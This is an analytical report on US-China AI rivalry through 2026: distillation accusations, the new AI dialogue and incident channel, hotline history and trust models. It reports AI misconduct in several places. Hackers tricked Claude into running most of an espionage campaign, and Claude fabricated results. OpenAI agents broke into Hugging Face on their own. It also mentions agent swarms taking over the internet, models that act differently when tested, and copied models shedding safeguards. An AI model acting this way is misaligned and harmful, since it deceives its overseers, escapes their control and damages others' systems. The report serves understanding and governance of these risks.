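DeepSeek has denied deliberate copying in R1's case. When *Nature* published the company's paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek said that its base model had been trained on ordinary web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. That could explain some resemblance, but not the accounts that OpenAI says DeepSeek staff used. The agencies also called DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the value of copied data. DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

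#### Beijing's reply

China's commerce ministry mostly replied with its usual defence that distillation is common practice, including among American companies. It also accused Washington of trying to keep a monopoly over computing power and data, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In the statement Xinhua reported, the ministry did not say whether the six companies had used disguised accounts.

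Beijing's comparison with American companies leaves out whether the developers permitted distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows it. But Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

Beijing has a stronger case when it complains of a double standard on data. American laboratories trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Companies that did this now want the law to protect what their models write. They can answer that they did not create thousands of false accounts to get the books, but authors might not consider that an important difference.

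The monopoly complaint also contains some truth, since a rule against using outputs to build competitors is meant to limit competition. But a company can refuse to help its rivals without having a monopoly, and American laboratories compete fiercely with one another. The ministry's statement that the accusation has no legal basis is harder to assess. The agencies refer to breaches of the companies' terms of use, which civil courts normally handle. The law is much less settled on whether copying a model's behaviour is also theft of a trade secret.

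The ministry threatened countermeasures but also offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI. An agreement on distillation would be difficult because the two governments have opposite interests. Distillation also creates a safety problem, since a copied model may keep the original's dangerous skills but lose its safeguards. The governments could more easily agree on this problem because neither gains if criminals have such a model.

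### Hacking and misbehaving agents

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign. The company said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored them. They had attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number. The hackers got Claude to perform an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the operation by persuading it that it was doing legitimate security work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

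Claude also invented some results. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its output. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims.

China's foreign ministry replied that it did not know the details and that China opposed and cracked down on hacking. Beijing has long said that Washington makes such accusations without evidence. Anthropic had given outsiders little to check, and several security specialists complained that it had not published the technical traces that would let others recognise the attackers or confirm who they were. Anthropic was well placed to describe what the hackers did because it could see their instructions to Claude, but its claim that the Chinese state was behind them is harder to verify.

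The case was awkward for Washington as well, because the hackers had used an American model. Much of the American argument for staying ahead of China depends on democratic countries' companies keeping their AI out of hostile hands. The chairmen's report of November 2026 describes nearly the reverse case, in which an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions over a few days in September and October, reportedly with a Chinese-made hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. Using a Chinese or American model does not make someone an agent of that country's government.

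American companies have also had trouble with their own AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were involved in an incident at Hugging Face, the American site where developers share open-weight models. Such incidents make it harder for the US government to present the dangers of advanced AI as coming from China.

### Amodei's essay and a paid campaign

The argument over which country endangers the world intensified on September 12, 2026, four days after the distillation advisory, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay calling for a global slowdown. He predicted that without one, swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, according to ABC News.

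The *Global Times* responded in an editorial that the essay was "packed with containment provisions" and amounted to a "Cold War playbook" for AI. This fairly described Amodei's call to keep the chip controls during a slowdown. But neither the editorial nor the foreign ministry's reply about fear-mongering addressed the warning about agents, which could be correct whatever Amodei thinks of China.

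Chinese officials take such risks seriously when the warning comes from within China. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Beijing might well have been more receptive to Amodei's prediction if a Chinese scientist had made it without the passages on export controls. By combining the two, Amodei made it easy for Chinese officials to treat the safety argument as a cover for the commercial one.

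Beijing had found better evidence of commercial motives in May 2026, when the American journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that a group called Build American AI had hired a marketing firm to run a social media influencer campaign. According to People's Daily, the influencers were to praise American AI and present Chinese AI as a threat to Americans' security, privacy, jobs and children. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai told the newspaper that such campaigns are meant to bring about tougher sanctions and protect American companies' market share.

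Build American AI is linked to Leading the Future, a political fund that is financed by people in the AI industry and opposes strict regulation. The campaign shows that some American alarm about Chinese AI is paid advertising, but not that the US government organised the campaign or that claims about Chinese models are false. CAISI's test results do not depend on the campaign. China also pays foreign influencers to praise it, so *People's Daily* is criticising a method that China itself uses.

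### Whose companies are more careful?

China has had more binding national rules for AI than the United States. Since August 2023 companies have had to register chatbots with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content. The United States still has no equivalent federal law, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

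The Chinese rules focus on different dangers from those that worry most AI safety researchers. The technical standard behind the security assessment lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. Beijing cites these rules as evidence that it regulates AI responsibly, but they also produce much of the censorship that Washington condemns. They apply to services for the public in China, so they do little to protect people abroad who download a Chinese model.

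The leading American AI companies scored higher than their Chinese competitors in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, for which independent experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D, as did the American companies Meta and xAI, and China's Alibaba received a D-minus. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

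Companies score higher on the index if they publish safety policies and answer questions about them, which is less common in China. The institute noted in an earlier edition that Chinese developers rely less on voluntary policies because the state already regulates them. That would explain part of the gap, but not why Kimi K3 attempted hacking tasks or why GLM-5.2 gave detailed answers to sensitive biological questions, both of which CAISI measured directly.

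American and Chinese companies differ most clearly in how they release models with dangerous abilities. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations and later sold a model of the same class with filters that it could update. Chinese developers usually publish their models' weights, and after that they cannot add safeguards or withdraw the models. Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* treats the popularity of these Chinese models as evidence that safety measures controlled by developers can achieve little.

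Moonshot has tried another approach, which works better with open weights. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would have less knowledge of them for anyone to unlock. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above the previous model's 33 percent.

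## May to December 2026: an AI dialogue agreed while the accusations continue

Trump discussed AI with Xi in Beijing in the middle of May 2026, three weeks after Kratsios accused Chinese companies of copying American models. The two presidents met again in Washington from September 23 to 25 and in Shenzhen on November 19. Over those six months, their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a line for warning each other of serious incidents, but they also made some of their harshest accusations.

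### The Beijing summit

During the May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety. He said the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). On May 19, Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry said the presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

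The two leaders agreed to an AI dialogue in principle. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that the leaders discussed a dialogue in May but did not formalise it. The White House gave AI little prominence. In the title of its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, it promised "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry.

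Bessent's explanation probably helped sell the talks at home, where officials had just accused China of theft on an industrial scale. But it also made the dialogue fragile, because China's policy is to catch up. If Washington is talking to Beijing because the United States is ahead, it may lose interest as that lead shrinks.

Little happened over the summer. In late July Bessent held a video call with He Lifeng, the vice premier who runs China's economic diplomacy. He Lifeng complained about recent American trade curbs. An American source complained that China had adopted measures to "deter lawful U.S. national security actions", and warned of consequences, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026).

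### New York, September 20

Bessent and He met again on September 20 at the Manhattan headquarters of the bank JPMorgan, twelve days after the American security agencies issued their distillation advisory and eight days after Amodei published his essay. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, also took part.

Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Before the meeting, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that the Americans also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories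 in both countries to share information about threats.

Greer said the talks did not cover the controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing had most wanted to reopen those controls.

Chinese officials were guarded about the result. Li called the talks "not bad". *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by China Daily, used the customary words "candid, in-depth and constructive" and did not mention Bessent's proposal. On September 24 a commerce ministry spokesperson, He Yadong, said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats had already met in Geneva, so it was the first only within that mechanism. His description also shows that Beijing had put AI on the agenda of its trade negotiators, alongside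 tariffs and investment.

### What the presidents agreed in Washington

Late on the night of September 25, after the Washington summit, the White House published a fact sheet that included both an AI dialogue and a communication channel. China published its version the next day. On the afternoon of September 25, before the fact sheet came out, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) had reported that the presidents finished without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

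The wording of the American text comes from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the wording of the Chinese text comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a notice of a few sentences.

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
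| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

The American and Chinese accounts differ only on what to call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence", and China's foreign ministry said only that China respected the American choice. The White House therefore seems to have presented a polite Chinese response as agreement.

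The name could matter, because if negotiators took "super intelligence" in its ordinary sense, the channel would not yet cover anything. The Trump administration probably has the same incidents in mind as Beijing, but the negotiators will need to put that in writing.

The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Neither statement explains which channel an official should use if the faulty AI belongs to the military.

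ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions that the summit left unresolved. Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Asked on September 28 whether the new dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, Guo welcomed it but said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026). This position meant that China could talk to the United States privately and still accuse it of unilateralism.

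### The Shenzhen summit

Bessent described the plans for the dialogue most fully on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said both countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

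The exchange on testing would be new. CAISI and a Shanghai laboratory have each tested the other country's models, but largely to judge them. The two governments could compare methods without handing over any model, and each could learn whether the other's tests would detect, for example, a model that helps people make biological weapons.

Two days after the speech, a China Daily editorial accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. It still supported the dialogue and said cooperation should come first. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad, another restriction of the kind the editorial had criticized. American newspapers were also reporting suspected Chinese espionage around Nvidia, and Beijing called the reports a smear.

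The mood was still friendly in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi met Trump at the airport, a courtesy he had not shown any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and that the two men hugged. They talked for about an hour on November 19. In his opening remarks, Trump spoke about Iran, shipping and sales for American farmers.

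Their public positions on AI sounded far apart. Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called on the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) drew the same contrast in its headline.

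Trump's and Xi's positions differ less than the headlines suggest. Trump was rejecting rules made by international bodies, while Xi was asking for coordination between two governments, and a president can reject the first and accept the second without contradiction. Trump also told NBC News that he and Xi thought guardrails were good, at least at a minimal level. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not got into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. Xi's appeal was equally short of detail, and nearly any government could endorse human control of AI as long as nobody specifies who must do what.

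#### Humans in military decisions

Bessent made the most specific claim about the meeting, saying that the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. If Beijing understands the agreement the same way, it goes well beyond the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

It is hard to tell how far beyond that the agreement goes, because Bessent described it in three ways in one interview. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", that the technology should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. The broadest version would require a person to take part when a drone chooses a target. Under the narrowest, a general could approve an offensive and then let drones choose their own targets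 throughout.

Either version would be hard for outsiders to verify. The narrow one would also require little change from either country's armed forces, since neither has proposed letting software start a war. Bessent presented it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, a claim that could be judged from a written text.

In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He argued that this competition would not affect the military agreement. He was also the American official in charge of the AI talks, so the same person was now discussing the dialogue and accusing China, sometimes within a few minutes.

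### Did the November round take place?

Both governments had promised to hold another round of the AI dialogue by the end of November. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. On November 24, the Chinese business magazine Caixin published Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which suggested that the two countries next discuss the duties developers must meet before they release a system. The caption above the article still gave November as the date of the next round.

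As of December 5, there were no public reports of whether the round took place, who attended or what it produced. The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen does not settle whether the round took place, because Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would "advance" the dialogue, which could mean a few sentences between the leaders or a separate session of officials.

Officials could have discussed AI without announcing it. The two governments held the first meeting of their new Board of Trade by video on November 13, and China's commerce ministry announced it six days later. But unreported talks cannot reassure the public, and they do little to show companies in either country what their governments expect of them.

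### What an incident channel would need

The incident channel is the most practical agreement between the two governments. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it could become the first Chinese-American mechanism specifically for managing an AI crisis. He said it would need designated contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency communication procedures. These would be meant to establish facts and intentions before either government misjudges the other.

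Lim and Kok report that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's platform on their own. If a similar swarm escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese cloud company, Chinese investigators would trace the attack to American servers and might conclude that the National Security Agency was responsible. If American officials called their Chinese counterparts within an hour, admitted the accident and explained how to recognise and block the agents, they could prevent further damage and retaliation.

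Several things would have to go right first. The laboratory would have to notice the escape and tell the American government. An official would have to decide the escape was serious enough to report to a rival. Someone in Beijing with the authority to respond would have to answer and then believe the explanation.

In October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a similar list of unresolved questions in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. They include what counts as a "major risk", which incidents a government must report and how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report. According to the commentary, without reports nobody can build up a record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. It quotes a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September, so both sides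 planned to take up specific problems in November.

| What the channel needs | What the governments had made public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A political decision to create it | Both announced one in September |
| Contacts who are always available | Neither had said who would staff it |
| A definition of an incident | Only "SI incidents" and "AI-related incidents" |
| A threshold for sending an alert | Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents and threats to national security |
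| A deadline and a list of facts to share | None, though Bessent wanted alerts to be prompt |
| A duty to reply | None |
| A way for governments to learn of incidents from companies | No joint arrangement |

The most serious gap may be the lack of a role for companies, which Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, pointed out to Lim and Kok. Governments do not run most frontier models and may be among the last to hear when something goes wrong with one. California's SB 53 generally gives large developers up to 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The 15-day deadline allows reasonable time for an investigation but is too long if Beijing needs to be warned.

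Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to Yuyuan Tantian that California could build trust and rules with China before the federal government, which might be slow. The state has most of the leading American laboratories and could compare reporting rules with Chinese regulators. But it could not speak for the American armed forces or intelligence agencies, which Beijing would suspect first in a crisis.

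### The record of earlier hotlines

The two countries have had direct lines before, and Chinese officials have often not answered them. Washington and Beijing set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, killing three Chinese journalists. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton for nearly a week.

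In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island, and American diplomats again spent hours trying to get through. The two defence ministries opened their own line in 2008. When an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call. His ministry said Washington had not created a "proper atmosphere" to talk.

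Specialists usually offer two explanations. The first is that Chinese officials need approval from the Party leadership before they say anything important to a foreign government, and the leaders need time to agree on a position. The second is that Beijing uses silence as a protest. Many Chinese strategists also argue that a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to operate closer to China, because the Americans would expect to resolve any accident by talking.

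Some of these explanations apply to AI more than others. The need for approval would be a severe problem, because a swarm of agents can spread through a network while officials wait for instructions. Negotiators could reduce the delay by giving technical staff permission in advance to exchange basic facts, such as the internet addresses involved. China would have less reason to stay silent in protest if the United States were calling to warn it about a danger to Chinese computers, though it might still be tempted to if the danger came from an American laboratory and the Chinese public was angry.

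A written duty to respond can help, though it may not last. In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that each government would respond promptly to the other's requests for help with cybercrime, and they planned a hotline for requests that stalled. Ministers met three times in just over a year. After Trump took office in 2017, the two governments replaced this arrangement with a new dialogue that met once, and by late 2018 the United States was accusing China of breaking its promises on hacking.

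The United States and the Soviet Union defined more clearly what they had to report. Under a 1971 agreement, each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Officials could recognise such an event fairly easily. AI incidents are much more varied, and laboratories see odd behaviour from their models all the time, so a vague duty to report them could produce either too many trivial alerts or none.

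Kelly and colleagues may therefore be right to emphasise in their title that the two governments need a "habit of talking". A channel left unused until a disaster would resemble the lines that failed. Officials who have exchanged routine messages every month are more likely to recognise a genuine alert and know whom to call, and they can also run drills.

### How much the agreement is worth

Some observers see the dialogue and channel as a modest but useful way to build confidence. Sun argues that the two governments need not trust each other first, only recognise that they share certain weaknesses. Harjani also considers the channel easy to achieve, but doubts that the governments will use it well. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make the new stability last longer, according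 to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports that analysts thought the channel might matter more in the long run than the extended tariff truce.

This view has one strong piece of evidence in its favour, which is that Beijing agreed to the channel even though Washington kept the chip controls out of the talks. In Geneva two years earlier, the chip dispute had taken up much of the day. Chinese leaders may have become more worried about runaway agents since then, or they may have decided that they had little to lose by opening a line of communication.

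Others could reasonably regard the dialogue as a by-product of the trade talks. Trade and finance officials negotiated it, the commerce ministry counts it as part of the trade consultations, and the presidents announced it alongside Chinese purchases of American coal. The link to trade is an advantage because both governments have too much money at stake to abandon that channel lightly. The September talks were the eighth round of trade consultations, whereas the Geneva dialogue met only once.

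The disadvantage is that an argument about tariffs could interrupt the discussion of AI. The current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. Trade negotiators are also unlikely to know how to classify a loss of control over a model, so the dialogue will need engineers and security officials. Neither government has announced such a team.

A harsher view is that the agreement is for show and leaves the race unchanged. Harjani said that "little will change" in the competition, because companies in both countries will keep pressing for an advantage. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said that Beijing sees American "zero sum" thinking as the main obstacle, although he expected some cooperation on common interests. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails and the chip rule of November 16 support the harsher view.

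But an incident channel would be worth having even if it did not slow the race, because its purpose is to stop an accident from turning into a conflict. It would be only a display if the governments never chose people to answer it, and so far they have not publicly done so. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could name those people without a US concession on chips or a Chinese one on surveillance.

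## Whether the accusations make safety cooperation less likely

Trump and Xi agreed to their AI dialogue after nine years of mutual accusations, so accusations do not make cooperation impossible, but they could make it rarer or weaker. An accusation can change what a government believes about its rival, make dealing with that rival politically riskier at home, or lead to a law that forbids cooperation whatever officials believe.

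### Belief, political cost and law

In his influential book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the American political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as an estimate of how likely another state is to return cooperation instead of taking advantage of it. A government can cooperate without being certain, as long as the chance is high enough given what it could gain or lose. Kydd argues that states raise each other's estimates through costly signals, which are acts that a state planning a betrayal would be reluctant to copy.

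An accusation should lower trust only if untrustworthy governments make such accusations more often than trustworthy ones. Washington and Beijing accuse each other so routinely that most new accusations reveal little about whether either can be trusted. An American official who hears China say again that the United States is overstretching the concept of national security learns almost nothing about what China would do with a warning about a runaway AI agent.

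If American agencies show that Chinese companies used thousands of false accounts to copy models, American officials have a reason to trust those companies less. That may make an agreement harder to reach, but the cause would be the companies' conduct rather than the accusation.

Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), explains how presenting an issue as a threat to the country's survival can make compromise politically difficult. If the audience accepts an official's claim that such a threat exists, the government can take measures it could not otherwise justify, and the issue is no longer open to ordinary bargaining. A government can cut a tariff in exchange for soybean purchases, but if it has told voters that a chip restriction protects them from a hostile army, trading the restriction away looks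 like giving up their safety. Before the Geneva talks of 2024, for example, American officials ruled out negotiating over technology protection. Chinese scholars use the term *fan anquanhua*, roughly "excessive securitization", for what Beijing calls overstretching national security.

The theory explains less well how quickly leaders can change course. The Trump administration's ban on the H20 chip, for example, lasted only three months. Such reversals also hurt some leaders less than others. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks, in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), asked Americans to judge hypothetical presidents and found that they gave a hawkish president more room than a dovish one to make peace with a rival. A president who has accused China loudly may therefore find it easier to sign an agreement, although the same accusations would make it harder for a more conciliatory successor to do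 so.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to share information about AI incidents honestly. Each government values the outcomes as follows.

| | The rival cooperates | The rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **I cooperate** | 3 | −2 |
| **I do not** | 2 | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2, on average, and holding back is worth 2*p*. Cooperating is the better choice if 5*p* − 2 is greater than 2*p*, which is true when *p* is greater than 2/3.

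If *p* starts at 0.7, cooperating is worth 1.5 and holding back 1.4, so the government narrowly prefers to cooperate. If the rival then makes an accusation that 90 percent of trustworthy rivals and 95 percent of untrustworthy ones would make, Bayes' rule gives a new *p* of (0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.95), or about 0.69. This is above 2/3, so the government still cooperates.

Next, suppose that accusations at home have made any deal with the rival unpopular, which lowers the government's payoff from cooperating by 0.4 whatever the rival does. The government now needs 5*p* − 2.4 to exceed 2*p*, so *p* must be greater than 0.8. With *p* at 0.69, cooperating is worth about 1.04 and holding back 1.38. The government therefore holds back, although it trusts its rival almost as much as before. A legal ban on cooperating would remove the option even if *p* were 1.

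The result depends on the numbers. If trustworthy rivals made the accusation only half the time, hearing it would cut *p* to about 0.55, and the loss of trust alone would end cooperation. A government that started with *p* at 0.9 would still cooperate despite the political damage. Three accusations would push *p* just below 2/3 if each were independent evidence, but a ministry repeating its position adds none.

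The two effects can also reinforce each other. If Beijing sees that cooperating has become politically damaging for an American president, it should expect less American cooperation and lower its own *p*. Political risk in one country then causes mistrust in the other, even though neither government has learned anything bad about its rival's intentions.

### What experiments and polls have found

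Nobody has measured how much cooperating with China on AI hurts leaders politically, but political scientists have tested how people react to international accusations. In survey experiments for *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2024), Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin had Americans read about US criticism of a foreign government. Some also read that government's reply that the United States had done something similar. The reply reduced their approval of the American position and their support for punishing the other country. The effect was larger when the American misdeed was similar and recent. Which country replied made little difference, and American rebuttals often failed to undo the effect.

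If this holds for AI, Beijing's claim that American companies distil Chinese models should work fairly well on Americans, because the conduct is similar and recent. References to Edward Snowden should work less well. But Chow and Levin measured support for criticism and punishment, and a person who wants fewer sanctions on China may not want joint safety work. Whataboutism might even weaken the demand for penalties and so make it easier for a president to cooperate.

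Foreign criticism can also backfire in the country it targets. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones's *Citizens and Condemnation* (2019) combined a survey experiment in China with a natural experiment, a survey already under way when President Barack Obama met the Dalai Lama. It found that criticism could make Chinese citizens more positive about their country's record, especially when they saw the criticism as a hostile power's attack on the nation. American accusations about surveillance may therefore help the Chinese government at home and make concessions look like surrender. However, the Party largely decides which foreign criticism the Chinese public hears, so Beijing is partly responsible for this effect and could reduce it by giving the accusations less publicity.

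In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience That the "China Model" Is Superior*, Daniel Mattingly and colleagues showed real messages from the Chinese and American governments' foreign media to more than 6,000 people in 19 other countries. The Chinese messages roughly tripled the share who preferred China's political model to the American one. The American messages also persuaded people, but less. The Chinese messages mostly promoted China's growth and competent leadership, so the experiment is better evidence for the appeal of Xi's training courses and weather warnings than of his complaints about hegemony. The researchers measured opinions shortly after people watched the messages, and the effect may fade.

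None of these experiments concerned AI, but an older survey did. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe questioned 2,000 Americans in 2018 and found that they tended to support both investing more in military AI and working with China to avoid an arms race, although a government often has to choose between the two.

Later polls suggest that American voters would give their leaders a fair amount of freedom to cooperate with China on AI safety. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research group, 80 percent of adults wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that year that 53 percent of Americans favoured friendly cooperation with China, up from 40 percent in 2024. The Pew Research Center found that the share calling China an enemy had fallen from 42 to 33 percent.

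Public opinion of China improved during a year in which Washington made many accusations against it. These polls did not cover a specific AI agreement, and support for "cooperation" can disappear once people hear what their country would have to concede. Still, the polls suggest that a president who cooperates with China faces political backlash less from ordinary voters than from members of Congress, officials and party activists, who pay attention to China policy.

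### What the two governments already have in common

American and Chinese policy documents on AI have enough in common to suggest that the accusations have not destroyed the basis for cooperation. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared the AI risks and ways of governing AI discussed in more than 40 government and company documents, which researchers fluent in both languages read in the original. It found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including the need for transparent algorithms and reliable systems, and the value of involving many groups in making rules.

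*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), an earlier comparison of public statements, found that important officials and scientists in both countries had acknowledged extreme risks. Chinese scientists had discussed "intelligence explosions" and systems that copy or modify themselves, and Americans had warned of losing control of AI. It also found a concern that appeared only on the Chinese side, that an AI model might break the Communist Party's rules on speech.

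Overlap between the two countries' documents is weak evidence that their governments would agree in practice. "Reliable" may mean accurate in one country and politically obedient in the other, and a document can list a risk without committing anyone to address it. But negotiators do not have to start by persuading each other that advanced AI is dangerous.

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall and colleagues examined which safety work rivals could share without helping each other compete. They considered whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. For example, working together on a test for bioweapons knowledge could reveal what each country knows about making such weapons. They concluded that rivals might be able to cooperate on ways to verify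 claims about AI systems and on shared protocols, such as common procedures for handling an incident.

Verification would also help with the accusations, because the two governments would have less need to argue about claims they could check. But the most useful checks require access to chips, data centres or models, and each government's suspicions give it a reason to refuse it.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed similar starting points at the Brookings Institution in October 2026, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Specialists could compare how they assess the risk of losing control of AI and how they test models that behave differently when they detect a test. Such exchanges could improve safety without either government promising to restrain itself. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested beginning with "selective sharing", in which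 officials would discuss limited information about incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating what each government must disclose.

### Talks that continued through the disputes

Scientists and former officials kept meeting while the governments' dialogue was frozen. Participants in these "track two" talks do not speak for their governments, so they can explore ideas without committing anyone. Brookings and Tsinghua University began a series on AI and national security in 2019, during the first Trump administration's trade war. Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brought together leading computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and China's Andrew Yao, in England in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024, Venice that September and Shanghai in July 2025.

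At the Beijing meeting, participants from both countries signed a statement of "red lines" for AI. Under it, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers. These limits are more specific than anything the two presidents have agreed on, apart from nuclear weapons. The meeting took place less than six months after Washington tightened its chip controls.

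Specialists at the meetings were able to agree despite the accusations between their governments. But the participants already wanted to cooperate, and they gave up nothing by signing. Chan stressed that an official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top". Track two talks can give a government a definition of an AI incident, but only officials can promise that their government will answer a call about one.

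American supporters of dialogue sometimes defend it at home with arguments that could reduce China's trust in it. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that talks show Washington where Chinese AI is going. She asked how Americans could otherwise understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", as the journalist Vincent Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. This argument may persuade a sceptical member of Congress, but it would also give a Chinese official who read it a reason to send delegates who know little and disclose even less.

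### Arms control after the "evil empire" speech

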